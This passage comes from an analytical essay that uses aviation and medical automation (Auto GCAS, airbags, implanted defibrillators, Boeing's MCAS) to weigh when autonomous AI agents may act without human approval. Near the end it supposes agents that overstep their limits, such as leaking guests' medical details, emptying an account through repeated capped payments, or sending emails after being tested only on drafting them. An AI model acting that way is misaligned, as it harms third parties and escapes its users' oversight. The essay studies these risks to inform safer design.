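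The Air Force Research Laboratory, which helped develop the system, has attributed about half of F-16 losses and 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to ground collisions. *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (Weber, 2024), an article from the same laboratory, gives the same figure for pilot deaths but puts aircraft losses at 26 percent. The two loss figures may cover different aircraft or years.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's undated summary, *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. This is the highest official count, but it may be out of date, since Air Education and Training Command's *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026) shows technicians still maintaining the equipment that March.

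Information about crashes that Auto GCAS failed to prevent is harder to find. The FAA VAIL Project claims that F-16s had no controlled flight into terrain in the eight years after the Air Force installed the system. Kevin Price, a fighter specialist at the Air Force laboratory, says it has "essentially solved the issue of ground collisions" on the F-16 models that carry it. Both claims come from people who develop such systems, and neither source examines the accidents individually. A fair tally would include any crash in which the pilot had switched the system off or the software had inhibited itself, since the designers chose to allow both. The laboratory claims only that the system can prevent 98 percent of ground collisions.

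### A version for light aircraft

Pilots of small private aircraft also fly into the ground without losing control, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has funded research on adapting the system to these aircraft. Light aircraft cannot always climb steeply enough to avoid the ground by pulling up, but they fly slowly enough to turn tightly. The software therefore has to choose among a straight climb, a climbing left turn and a climbing right turn.

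In *Analysis of the Ground Collision Avoidance System*, Hook, Urban and colleagues (2025) tested NASA software tuned for the Cessna 172, a small propeller aircraft. They simulated more than 60,000 random combinations of flight condition and terrain, and an autopilot they had built flew the recoveries. The aircraft avoided the ground in 98.45 percent of cases. Left turns had the lowest success rate, 96.61 percent, and the software also predicted their paths less accurately. Many of the failures occurred in steep mountains at speeds close to the minimum needed for the wings to produce enough lift.

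To measure how often the software would take over needlessly, the researchers used position data that Cessnas had broadcast around Van Nuys Airport in Los Angeles, covering more than 8,000 flights and 3,000 hours. They estimated details missing from the broadcasts, such as how far the aircraft was banking, and checked when the software would have activated. It would have done so needlessly at least once in 34.05 percent of the flights, mostly near airports, where pilots fly toward the ground on purpose, such as in practice landings and training for emergency landings. Errors in the broadcast altitudes caused some of the false activations, so the true figure could be somewhat lower.

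Small private aircraft in the United States have about one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours, and Hook and colleagues estimate that ground collision avoidance might prevent up to a quarter of them, or one preventable accident per 400,000 hours or so. At the Van Nuys rate, those hours would include roughly 370,000 flights with a needless activation, so *p*, the chance that an activation is genuine, is about 3 in a million. If a fatal accident costs $20 million, an invented figure, the system passes the rough test only if a needless activation costs less than about $50 on average. One sudden climb into other traffic could cost far more. Van Nuys isn't typical of all flying, but the estimate would have to be wrong by a very large factor before the 98 percent protection rate could settle whether the system is worth having.

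LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System*, report a more encouraging result: an experimental version made few needless activations in 53 flights totaling 61 hours, even near airports. They also report critical deficiencies in the NASA software. The two studies used different versions of the software, which may explain part of the disagreement, but 61 hours is a small sample compared with 3,000.

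Their report is a roadmap for certifying the system in light aircraft. They wrote it as FAA contractors and offer it as a foundation for FAA guidance and updated industry standards, but it carries a notice that it isn't FAA policy. They argue that regulators can reuse most existing rules for autopilots, terrain warnings and the devices that keep airliners apart. But they find no straightforward way to specify how often the system may fail to avoid the ground. They also want fewer nuisance activations than existing terrain warnings produce, and a disconnect that gives the pilot immediate manual control.

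They also propose that Auto GCAS send its commands through a separate autopilot that moves the controls only at normal rates, whatever command it receives. A fault in the collision software could still steer the aircraft the wrong way, but not violently, and the pilot would have some time to disconnect it.

### How pilots came to accept it

Pilots did not welcome the system at first. ASASI's *Distrust of Automation* (2021), a set of slides from a society of air safety investigators, describes "fierce resistance" from them despite the lives it might save. For *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, Koltai, Ho and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 experimental test pilots who had flown with the system. They heard that some decision makers believed good pilots don't crash, summed up as "CFIT weeds out the weak" (CFIT is controlled flight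 into terrain). That belief was hard to reconcile with cases like that of Major Aaron George, a pilot in the squadron that later tested Auto GCAS, who according to Air Force Reserve Command died in such a crash in 2001 in a jet without it. Supporters eventually promoted the system as an improvement in combat capability as well as safety, partly because combat systems attracted money more easily.

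Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, examined why the test pilots came to trust the system. The main reason was that it avoided false alarms. The pilots also valued the chevrons, a recovery that matched their own training, and the reliability they had seen in flight tests. Lyons and colleagues do not report the ability to override the system as a factor.

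The saves can't explain the test pilots' trust either, because Koltai and colleagues presented their findings in the summer of 2014, before the first save. The test record mattered to these pilots instead. In the final programme, which ended in 2010, the system flew 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. Saves may have done more to persuade the ordinary squadrons that came later.

Another survey result suggests that the test pilots were not relying on a veto. Niedober and colleagues report that when the pilots were asked for the highest level of automation they would accept in Auto GCAS, 65 percent chose one at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the human what it did. Lower levels on the same scale let the human approve or veto the action before it happens.

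Pilots may still have accepted Auto GCAS only because they could override it. Defense One's *Lifesaving Auto GCAS Software being integrated into first F-35s* (2020), a sponsored article, confirms that the pilot can override the recovery, and every pilot in these studies knew that the system had an off switch. Nobody has compared Auto GCAS with a version that lacks an off switch. Plausibly, the off switch made pilots willing to try the system, and the rarity of false alarms made them willing to leave it on. The evidence can't settle this, because it comes from 15 pilots who had all worked on the project.

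Auto GCAS fits Inagaki and Sheridan's conjecture that people resist a machine when it blocks what they are trying to do. It takes over more forcefully than the steering wheel in Inagaki's driving simulator, but it rarely interferes with what the pilot wants because it waits until a conscious pilot would already have pulled up.

Lyons and colleagues also worry that pilots may trust the system too much. A pilot who expects it to save him may fly more recklessly, and could use the chevrons to judge how close to the ground he can go.

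### Steering instead of stopping

Auto GCAS is narrow, specified in advance and verified, which are three of the four features in the usual reply to the airbag argument. The fourth is stopping something, but Auto GCAS instead takes a fast jet through a violent manoeuvre. Pilots came to accept it anyway, so by the test proposed earlier for critics of the analogy, stopping was incidental. A low rate of false alarms did matter, since pilots turned off the warning systems that lacked it.

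As with the reactor trip, engineers know the whole action Auto GCAS will take before the event. On a fighter, the system has one manoeuvre, which lasts seconds and leaves the aircraft climbing. The light-aircraft version chooses among three manoeuvres, which is still few enough to test each one separately. Hook and colleagues did so and found that the left turn was weaker than the others.

The trigger is also more complicated than a reactor's. The software has to calculate the last moment for a recovery from a map, the aircraft's position and a model of how it flies, because no single instrument measures that moment. A defender of autonomous agents can fairly say that people have accepted a machine that acts on a prediction. But engineers could check this prediction against real flights and keep its errors within 1.5 seconds, and the calculation would work equally well if the pilot were an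 AI program. No comparable map exists of the harm an agent might do with an email account and a payment card, and there is usually no way to calculate the last moment when a person could still prevent it.

How long the machine has control also matters. Auto GCAS returns control to the pilot within seconds. An agent arranging a conference without supervision would keep its authority for the whole task, including hours when someone could easily have answered a question.

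## Airbags and implanted defibrillators: devices accepted although they sometimes injure

Pilots came to accept Auto GCAS although it acts instead of stopping, but its designers put "do no harm" ahead of everything else. Airbags and implanted defibrillators cannot meet that standard, because they work by striking or shocking the body. Both sometimes injure the people they are meant to protect, and airbags have killed some of them. Both are still widely used, airbags because the US government required carmakers to fit them and defibrillators because heart patients choose to have them.

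### From the crash to the inflated bag

An airbag's sensors measure how sharply the car is slowing down. *The Air Bag System for Frontal Crashes*, a guide from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, gives the usual trigger as a deceleration similar to hitting a solid barrier at 8 to 14 miles per hour. Hitting a parked car of similar size at 28 miles per hour is roughly equivalent to hitting the barrier at 14, because the parked car absorbs some of the energy.

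Once the deceleration passes the trigger level, the system ignites a propellant, and the gas forces the bag out through its cover. The bag unfurls in 30 to 55 milliseconds, according to the repair-trade site AA1Car. The reference publisher EBSCO reports that early engineers knew a useful airbag had to detect the crash and fill within 40 milliseconds. If inflation takes 30 of those, about 10 are left for the decision to deploy, while a driver needs closer to a second to react.

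An airbag's trigger can be very crude. A few older Jaguars and Toyotas had a purely mechanical one, in which a hard enough jolt released a firing pin. Even an electronic sensor can fire the bag when the underside of the car hits something low in the road, because the car does decelerate, even though its front is undamaged.

An airbag deploys once and deflates quickly, so it gives no protection if the car then hits something else. It doesn't stop the car or bring it to a safe state, and nobody can undo the deployment.

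### Lives saved and lives lost

In 1983 only 14 percent of American drivers wore a seat belt, although a lap-and-shoulder belt cuts the risk of death in the front seats by 45 percent. General Motors had sold airbags as an option in the mid-1970s but dropped them after fitting as many as 10,000 vehicles, claiming that customers weren't interested. NHTSA's *Special Crash Investigations* describes the federal requirements that followed. Starting with the 1987 models, carmakers had to phase in airbags or automatic belts, both of which work without any action by the occupant. In 1991 Congress required front airbags in all new cars by late 1997 and in light trucks a year later.

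The driver's airbag reduces the risk of death by 31 percent in head-on crashes and by 11 percent across all crashes. NHTSA's *Counts of Frontal Air Bag Related Fatalities and Seriously Injured Persons* (2009) gives totals to the start of that year, from which the ratios below follow:

| Airbag | Estimated lives saved | Confirmed deaths caused | Saved per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver's | 23,127 | 100 | about 230 |
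| Front passenger's | 5,117 | 196 | about 26 |
| Both | 28,244 | 296 | about 95 |

NHTSA calculates the number of lives saved using the airbag's average effectiveness, but it confirmed the deaths by investigating individual crashes, and only those of minor to moderate severity. In a severe crash it would be hard to tell whether the airbag or the impact killed someone, so the count of 296 deaths is probably too low. The true number would have to be many times higher to change the overall balance. Airbags have also continued to save lives. NHTSA's *Lives Saved in 2017 by Restraint Use and Minimum-Drinking-Age Laws* (2019) credits frontal airbags with saving 2,790 lives in that one year.

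The balance of lives saved and lost looked much worse for passenger airbags in November 1996. NHTSA estimated then that they had saved 164 people, and it had identified 31 crashes in which a passenger airbag had killed a child. That is about five people saved for each child killed.

Nearly all the victims had been in the path of the bag or its cover as it burst out. A rear-facing infant seat puts a baby's head close to the dashboard, and short drivers tend to sit close to the steering wheel. Of the 183 children killed by passenger airbags, 115 were not properly belted and slid forward when the driver braked before the impact. But some parents had followed the instructions for the seat. In September 1995, a five-month-old girl in California who was correctly strapped into a rear-facing seat died in a Toyota Camry whose speed changed by less than 10 miles per hour.

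In these cases, the sensor had correctly detected a crash and the airbag had inflated as designed, but the sensor couldn't detect who was sitting in front of the bag. The government's crash tests used a dummy the size of an average man, so an airbag could pass them all and still kill a baby. *Advanced Air Bag Technology Assessment* (Phen, Dowdy and colleagues, 1998), a study by NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, attributed the injuries to the design of the bag and the variability of crashes.

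The rough test for acting at once leaves out this kind of harm, because *C* covers only activations without a hazard. For a device that uses force, the test needs another term for the harm the action does when the hazard is real.

### Weaker bags, off switches and the back seat

NHTSA warned parents as early as 1991 about placing rear-facing child seats in front of airbags. In 1997 it changed its certification test so that carmakers could fit less forceful airbags, and the new ones inflated with 24 to 30 percent less force. Later that year it let owners apply for permission to have an off switch installed. A 2000 rule required airbags designed to do less harm to children and small adults, and all new light vehicles had to comply by September 2007. Many of these systems sense the weight or position of the person in the seat and either keep the airbag from inflating or inflate it more gently.

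Confirmed airbag deaths fell from 52 in 1997 to one in 2008. Much of the decline came from parents moving young children to the back seat. In 1996, 78 percent of people surveyed thought a young child could safely ride in front of a passenger airbag, but by 2002 only 18 percent did. In three states that NHTSA studied, the share of infants and toddlers riding in front fell from 26 percent in 1995 to 8 percent in 2001. Airbag deaths in that age group fell by almost the same proportion, about two-thirds. But the number of cars with passenger airbags grew several times over in those years, so the move to the back seat can't explain the whole improvement. *Front Air Bag Nondeployments in Frontal Crashes*, a research review, concludes that redesigning airbags reduced child deaths without any apparent loss of protection for adults.

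The original airbags were therefore more forceful than they needed to be, and society had accepted them anyway, as it had the early reactor trips. Making them safer also depended on people changing where they sat. That was feasible because the precautions were easy to explain: children should ride in the back, and drivers should sit about ten inches from the steering wheel. It is harder to tell people how to avoid being harmed by an agent that can do many different things.

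### How a defibrillator classifies a heartbeat

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator, or ICD, is a small battery-powered device under the skin, usually with a wire running into the heart. Doctors offer it to people at high risk of ventricular fibrillation, in which the heart's lower chambers quiver instead of pumping. A patient in fibrillation passes out within seconds and usually dies within minutes without an electric shock.

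An implanted defibrillator times the heartbeats continuously. According to *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks*, the heart rate must first stay above a programmed limit for a programmed time before the device treats it. Running upstairs can also produce a fast rate, so the device has to distinguish ventricular tachycardia, a fast rhythm that begins in the lower chambers and can turn deadly, from fast rhythms that begin higher up and are usually less dangerous. It does so partly by analysing the shape of the electrical signal that accompanies each beat.

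If the rhythm meets the criteria, the ICD often paces the heart first, sending a short burst of weak pulses slightly faster than the heart's own rhythm to interrupt the tachycardia. If that fails, or if the rhythm is fast enough to suggest fibrillation, it delivers a shock.

Doctors call an ICD treatment appropriate if the dangerous kind of rhythm was present, and inappropriate if it wasn't. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* (Noordman, Rienstra and colleagues, 2023) adds a category of unnecessary treatments, in which the rhythm was real but would have ended by itself. About 35 percent of ventricular tachycardias end by themselves, and Noordman and colleagues report that probably fewer than a third of treatments save a life. For an ICD, then, *p* is lower than the chance that the device has identified the rhythm correctly.

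### A trial of slower defibrillators

Doctors used to set ICDs to act within a second or two, on the reasonable assumption that delay was dangerous. The MADIT-RIT trial tested that assumption. Its researchers randomly assigned 1,500 patients to one of three settings. The patients had weak hearts but no history of dangerous ventricular rhythms. The American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012) summarises the design and results:

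| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 514 | 500 | 486 |
| Wait at 170–199 beats a minute | 2.5 seconds | No treatment | 60 seconds |
| Wait at 200 or more | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 12 seconds (2.5 from 250) |
| Had inappropriate treatment | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| Had an inappropriate shock | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| Had appropriate treatment | 22% | 9% | 6% |
| Died | 6.6% | 3.2% | 4.3% |

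With the conventional setting, almost as many patients received an inappropriate first treatment as received one for a real ventricular arrhythmia. Both slower settings cut inappropriate treatments by at least three-quarters. They also cut appropriate treatments, but the lost treatments do not appear to have been saving lives, since patients on the slower settings fainted no more often than those on the conventional setting and fewer of them died.

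The result for deaths is less certain than that for inappropriate treatment. The percentages correspond to about 34 deaths in the conventional group, 16 in the high-rate group and 21 in the delayed group. Chance could plausibly explain the difference for the delayed setting but is unlikely to explain the one for the high-rate setting. The American College of Cardiology calls the results "hypothesis generating". Boston Scientific, which makes ICDs, funded the trial.

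Pacing is the most likely cause of the extra deaths, since it can turn a stable tachycardia into a faster one or into fibrillation, and inappropriate pacing affected 17 percent of the conventional group and 2 or 3 percent of the others. The three groups had similar numbers of shocks, so shocks can't account for much of the difference. If this explanation is right, pacing, though gentler than shocks, did more harm because the device used it so often.

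*AHA*, Stuart's news report on the trial, quotes an editorial by Bruce Wilkoff, a cardiologist at the Cleveland Clinic. As a general rule, Wilkoff advised "waiting for certainty of detection before implementing therapy", and he accepted that ICDs would then miss some important rhythms.

This complicates premise 2, that society lets machines act alone because people are too slow. An unconscious patient can't respond, so the ICD has to act without approval, but that doesn't mean it should act as fast as it can. Waiting raises *p*, because harmless rhythms have time to end, and in this trial it seems to have led to very few missed emergencies. Inagaki and Sheridan made a similar point about automatic brakes, which can wait longer than a warning can.

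### Inappropriate shocks since the trial

Noordman and colleagues report that 7 percent of patients whose defibrillators had modern settings received inappropriate shocks over four years. *Incidence and risk factors for first and recurrent ICD shock therapy*, a single-hospital study with a median follow-up of more than four years, found that one patient in eight had an appropriate shock and that inappropriate shocks were about one-fifth as common.

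Newer defibrillators that keep the wire outside the heart and blood vessels have higher rates of inappropriate shocks. One type, the extravascular ICD, gave them to 9.8 percent of patients in the first year and 17.5 percent within three years, according to *Performance and Safety of the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through Long-Term Follow-Up*. Its wire often picks up signals from the heart's upper chambers, which the device counts as extra beats. The manufacturer added software to filter out these signals, and *Real-World Experience With the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through 1 Year* reports a first-year rate of 7.1 percent with the new version, though better surgical technique and choice of patients may have contributed to the drop.

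Children also fare worse than adults with implanted defibrillators. *Implantable Cardioverter‐Defibrillators in Children*, which covers 14 years of patients, found that 22 percent received inappropriate shocks, some triggered by a normal fast heartbeat during exercise. The rate dropped quickly after doctors raised the heart-rate limits and lengthened the delays before a shock in 2013 and 2014, and the devices remained just as sensitive to deadly rhythms.

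### A veto that works when the patient is silent

Noordman and colleagues propose an app that would let patients veto a treatment from their implanted defibrillator. The device would send an alarm to a phone or watch, and the patient could press a button to withhold the treatment. A patient who had passed out wouldn't press it, so the treatment would go ahead. For very fast rhythms, the device could override the button. The app is hypothetical, and its drawbacks include hacking, distraction while driving and a bystander pressing the button by mistake. But wearable defibrillators already let patients abort a shock by pressing two buttons at once, and this has prevented inappropriate shocks.

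A developer might copy the design for an agent, which would announce its next step and proceed unless someone objected within a minute. The design makes sense for a heart patient because one who doesn't answer is probably unconscious, which is evidence that the shock is needed. But silence from a manager isn't evidence for or against the agent paying the deposit, since the manager is probably in a meeting.

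### Who agreed to the risk

A patient who chooses an implanted defibrillator can learn roughly how often it saves people like her and how often it shocks them by mistake. Because she bears the risk and gets the benefit, she may reasonably accept an error rate that would be intolerable if a stranger imposed it on her. But not everyone at risk has consented. Parents decide for young children, and a patient who gets a shock while driving may hit someone else. Many countries therefore restrict driving after a shock.

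Consent can't justify airbags, because owners need the regulator's permission for an off switch and passengers get whatever the car has. The benefits and harms also fall on different people. About 60 percent of the people NHTSA estimates airbags saved weren't wearing a seat belt, and most of them could have worn one. About 65 percent of the people it counted as killed by airbags were children, who seldom decide where they sit or whether anyone straps them in.

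The case for airbags has to be that they save far more people than they kill and that a legislature, answerable to the people at risk, decided to require them. By 1996 passenger airbags had saved more people than they had killed, but safety officials still treated the deaths of children as an emergency, and they had investigators who could trace each death to the airbag. A favourable total was evidently not enough when so many of those killed were children, who could not protect themselves. The rough test has the same weakness, since it adds up harms without accounting for who suffers them.

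### An agent whose mistakes fall on other people

Some of an agent's mistakes, such as deleting a user's holiday photographs, hurt only that user. The implanted defibrillator is a fair precedent for letting her take that risk, provided that someone can tell her how often agents make such mistakes on tasks like hers, so that her consent is informed.

Suppose an agent arranging a conference sends the guests' medical and dietary details to the wrong hotel. The organiser accepted that risk in exchange for less work. The guests didn't accept it and gain almost nothing from the agent's speed, so her consent can't justify the harm to them. The airbag is a closer precedent for this case than the defibrillator, and it requires more than the user's agreement. It also requires a public decision, good evidence of a large benefit, and someone who traces the injuries and can make manufacturers change the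 product.

A defender of agents can reasonably object that this is too strict, since the organiser could have given the same job to a careless temp without asking the guests or needing a law to authorise it. Societies let people impose ordinary risks on each other, usually by making someone liable for the damage, and a user or developer who accepted liability for an agent could claim the same treatment. Liability would cover a double booking or a lost deposit, which money can put right, but it works much less well for a leaked medical history. This defence also rests on liability and a comparison with human employees, who can usually be asked to check before they send anything, so the airbag no longer supports it.

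## MCAS on the Boeing 737 MAX: an automatic protection that contributed to two crashes

On two Boeing 737 MAX flights, an automatic system called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down to correct a condition that didn't exist, whereas the airbags that killed children had responded to real crashes. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the sea off Indonesia in October 2018, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed near Addis Ababa in March 2019, killing 346 people in total.

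### A system for the feel of the controls

An aircraft's *angle of attack* is the angle at which its wings meet the oncoming air. If this angle grows too large, the wings stall, losing much of their lift. US rules require the pilot to feel firm resistance when pulling the control column back toward a stall. The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted higher and farther forward. According to a review by the FAA (2020), these engines made the column feel lighter than the rules allow in a few unusual manoeuvres, such as a tight turn at high speed or a slow approach to a stall.

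Boeing's remedy used the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots control the nose from moment to moment with the column, which moves hinged panels at the back of the stabiliser. They can also tilt the whole stabiliser, which is called trimming, so that the aircraft holds its attitude without constant pulling or pushing. MCAS operated only with the wing flaps retracted and the autopilot off. When a sensor registered a high angle of attack, MCAS tilted the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees per second to push the nose down, without requiring the pilot's approval. The pilot then had to pull harder to keep the nose up.

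MCAS, which Euronews (2019) and other news outlets describe as an anti-stall system, was protective in the loose sense that a heavier control column discourages a pilot from stalling. But Boeing didn't add it to make up for slow pilot reactions, so premise 2 of the airbag argument hardly applied. An activation also had little benefit, since the aircraft's basic stall behaviour still met the rules when Boeing and the FAA later tested stalls with MCAS off. By the rough test for acting at once, MCAS was worth having only if a mistaken activation did almost no harm.

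### From 0.6 degrees to 2.5

Boeing first designed MCAS only for high-speed turns. It could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, and it activated only when both the angle of attack and the g-forces were high. Flight tests then showed that the control column was also too light at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to slow flight. A stabiliser has to move farther in slower air to have the same effect, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. It also dropped the g-force condition, because a slow approach to a stall doesn't produce strong g-forces. The more powerful version therefore relied on the angle of attack alone to detect trouble.

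The original version of MCAS adjusted the trim at 0.27 degrees per second, so it would have finished in a little over two seconds, before most pilots could react, and left the aircraft slightly out of trim. The later version could run for more than nine seconds unless a pilot interrupted it. Boeing judged the later version no more dangerous than the first and did not send the FAA an updated formal safety analysis. AIN's *Review Panel Faults FAA, Boeing in Max Certification Report* (2019) reports that the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of regulators, found that the FAA knew too little about what MCAS did to assess Boeing's work properly.

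The limit of 2.5 degrees applied to each activation, not to the total. Pilots could stop MCAS at any time by trimming the other way with switches on the control wheel, but this also reset it. If the sensor still showed a high angle five seconds later, MCAS activated again. KNKT's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the Indonesian safety committee's final report on the Lion Air crash, explains that the design assumed pilots would trim all the way back, so that each activation would start from neutral. Before the last minute of the flight, the Lion Air aircraft's stabiliser was usually at 5 or 6 units on a scale where one unit is one degree and zero is fully nose-down. Two or three uncorrected activations would have used up the whole range.

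The MAX had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one on each flight. Two flight control computers, each connected to the sensor on its own side, took turns running MCAS from flight to flight. Certification rules require more redundancy for failures with worse consequences. Boeing expected pilots to correct an unwanted activation quickly, so it rated the failure as "major", a category that did not require a second sensor.

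The pilots Boeing was relying on had not heard of MCAS. KNKT found no information about it in the flight manual or in crew training. Boeing wanted the FAA to treat the MAX as another version of the 737, so that 737 pilots would need little new training and no simulator sessions. In 2016 Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the manual, saying pilots would rarely encounter it, and the FAA agreed.

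### Eleven minutes on Lion Air 610

The day before the crash, mechanics in Denpasar replaced the aircraft's left angle-of-attack sensor. A repair shop had miscalibrated the replacement, which read about 21 degrees too high, and the mechanics' installation test didn't reveal the error. On the next flight, to Jakarta, MCAS activated repeatedly until the crew used two cutout switches to disconnect the stabiliser's motor. They landed safely, but their fault report didn't mention the switches or the stall warning that had continued throughout the flight.

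A different crew took off in the same aircraft the next morning. KNKT reconstructed their flight from its recorders. The times below are local:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 6:20:35 | The nose lifts, and the captain's control column starts shaking to warn of a stall |
| 6:20:44 | The first officer reports that the two airspeed displays disagree |
| 6:21:52 | He asks air traffic control for a place to hold and reports a flight control problem |
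| 6:22:33 | The flaps finish retracting, and automatic nose-down trim runs for about 10 seconds |
| 6:22:41 | The captain calls for the flaps to come out again |
| 6:25:27 | The flaps finish retracting a second time; MCAS activates, and the captain trims back |
| 6:25:40 to 6:30:42 | MCAS activates 20 more times, and the crew trims back each time |
| 6:30:48 | The captain asks the first officer to take over |
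| 6:31:00 | Nose-down trim runs for 8 seconds; the first officer trims back for 1 |
| 6:31:27 | MCAS runs for another 8 seconds while he pulls with a force of 82 pounds |
| 6:31:46 | The aircraft is descending at more than 10,000 feet a minute |
| 6:31:54 | The flight data recording ends |

For five minutes the captain kept the aircraft under control by undoing most of what MCAS did. He then handed control to the first officer, apparently without explaining how much he had been trimming. In the last minute, the first officer trimmed nose-up for a total of about 10 seconds, while the automatic system trimmed nose-down for more than 20. With the flaps retracted, his switches moved the stabiliser more slowly than MCAS did. One four-second press moved it half a unit nose-up, and the next MCAS activation moved it two units nose-down. The stabiliser went from 5.4 units to 0.3, and by then he could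 not raise the nose even by pulling with 93 pounds of force.

### The response Boeing expected

Boeing assumed that pilots would recognise an unwanted activation and start correcting it within three or four seconds. If the activations continued, pilots were supposed to treat them as a runaway stabiliser, a failure for which they had memorised a procedure, and use the cutout switches. A congressional investigation criticised the assumed response times, according to Business Jet Traveler. During development, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and judged the result catastrophic.

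The Lion Air captain was quicker than that. After the flaps had retracted for the second time, he and the first officer interrupted the first activation within about two seconds and nearly all the others within seven. Their speed didn't save them, because each correction only reset MCAS. They needed to identify the problem, but the same faulty sensor triggered several other warnings that made this harder. The stick shaker continued for most of the flight, and the airspeed and altitude displays disagreed. The first officer spent more than a minute looking for the checklist for unreliable airspeed, which does not deal with the stabiliser.

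On other 737s, pilots can stop the stabiliser from trimming nose-down by pulling back on the column, which is their natural reaction. On the MAX, Boeing disabled this protection while MCAS was active because MCAS had to work even when the pilot was pulling back. MCAS also moved the stabiliser intermittently, whereas pilots would expect a runaway stabiliser to move continuously. The revised checklist covers stabiliser movement that is inappropriate for the flight conditions as well as continuous movement.

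A message that the two sensors disagreed might have helped the crew or the mechanics find the fault. Boeing had intended every MAX to show this message, but the software enabled it only if the airline had bought an optional angle-of-attack display. About 20 percent of airlines had bought the display, but Lion Air had not. Boeing discovered the mistake in 2017, decided it did not affect safety, and planned to correct it in 2020.

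### The dispute over the crews

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to tell pilots how to respond to such a failure. It had concluded that an average crew with no prior knowledge could work out the problem, because the crew that flew the plane from Denpasar had done so. That was weak evidence, since the next crew had failed to.

The Ethiopian crew, flying four months after that order, used the cutout switches. But they had left the engines near take-off thrust, and the aircraft was soon going too fast for them to turn the manual trim wheel. They then appear to have reconnected the electric trim, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

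Investigators disagreed about how much the crew's actions mattered. The Indonesian report on Lion Air lists nine contributing factors, including design, training and maintenance (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*). The Ethiopian report gives MCAS alone as the probable cause, according to Flightradar24. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) helped with that investigation and published its own comments because the Ethiopian report had left them out (NTSB, 2022). It later repeated its complaint that the report paid too little attention to human performance, and disputed several findings (NTSB, 2023). The Ethiopian investigators blamed the sensor failure on an electrical fault, while the NTSB thought a bird strike had probably caused it. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some people involved thought pilot performance had played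 a greater role than the design.

Congressional investigators focused on Boeing and the regulator. *After 18-Month Investigation, Chairs DeFazio and Larsen Release Final Committee Report* (2020), a press release from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, quotes their finding of "faulty technical assumptions by Boeing's engineers" and "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA". The committee's majority staff wrote the report. National interests may also have influenced the dispute over Flight 302, since the aircraft was American and the Ethiopian state owned the airline.

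A better-prepared crew might well have saved either flight. That would be a good reason to improve training, but it doesn't justify the original design, which had to be safe with the crews airlines actually employ. The FAA eventually took this view and required that safe flight after any foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system not depend on how quickly the crew carries out an emergency procedure.

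### What Boeing changed

The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the Ethiopian crash and cleared it to fly again in November 2020. The main changes to MCAS were these:

| | Original design | Redesign |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | One sensor | Both sensors; MCAS switches off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees |
| Repetition | Can activate again five seconds after a pilot trims | One activation each time the angle of attack becomes high |
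| Total movement | Up to 2.5 degrees each time, wherever the stabiliser already is | Stops while pilots can still hold level flight with the column alone |
| Pilots' knowledge | Not in the manual or training | Revised procedures and required training |

When the two sensors disagree, the computer can't determine which is wrong, whereas a reactor's four channels can outvote a faulty one. Switching MCAS off is sensible because the aircraft can fly safely without it. The 5.5-degree threshold allows for ordinary differences between sensors on opposite sides of the nose, and is far below the 21-degree difference on the Lion Air flight.

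After the Indonesian report appeared, Boeing said that MCAS would "only turn on if both AoA sensors agree". But in the system the FAA approved, MCAS keeps working with one sensor if the electronics detect that the other sensor's circuit has failed. The FAA accepted this because a second, independent failure on the same flight is extremely unlikely and could cause only one activation.

Comparing sensors also gives no protection if both are wrong in the same way, for example because one workshop miscalibrated them. The limit on total movement still works in that case because it depends on the stabiliser's position, not the angle-of-attack readings. It is the most valuable of the three changes because it limits the harm even from faults the designers did not anticipate.

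The review also found a very unlikely computer fault that could move the stabiliser and would have required the pilots to respond promptly. Boeing added a monitor in which each computer checks the other's trim commands and blocks them if they are wrong for a total of one second. This is the kind of guard proposed earlier for agents, and people would be too slow to do its job reliably.

The FAA handled all the approvals for the MCAS changes itself, although it often delegates some of this work to manufacturers' staff. Its review took more than 60,000 hours. The simulator tests included airline crews with different levels of experience, as well as Boeing's pilots.

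### Why speed and a narrow task were not enough

MCAS is a good test of the airbag argument because the redesign kept MCAS's purpose, speed and normal activation threshold. Regulators grounded the aircraft with the first version and cleared it with the second, so a fast response and a narrow task can't have been enough for regulators to accept it. Boeing made the changes together, so the case doesn't show which individual changes regulators would have insisted on.

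MCAS also shows that "specified in advance", one of the features in the usual reply to the argument, is too weak a requirement. Engineers had specified exactly when and how MCAS should act, and on the Lion Air flight it followed those rules. But the rules depended on a sensor reading, and nobody had ensured that the reading was right or that the response would be safe if it was wrong. The redesign added a check on the reading, a limit on the cumulative effect, and a way for pilots to override MCAS through ordinary use of the control column.

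Developers can make the same mistake with a general-purpose agent if they limit each action but not the total. An agent that may spend $100 per payment, with no limit on the number of payments, can empty an account without breaking its rule. Developers can also repeat Boeing's increase from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees by testing an agent that drafts emails and later allowing it to send them. The agent may make no more mistakes than before, but during the tests a person could still catch them.

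## The Iberian blackout of 2025: protective disconnections that spread a failure

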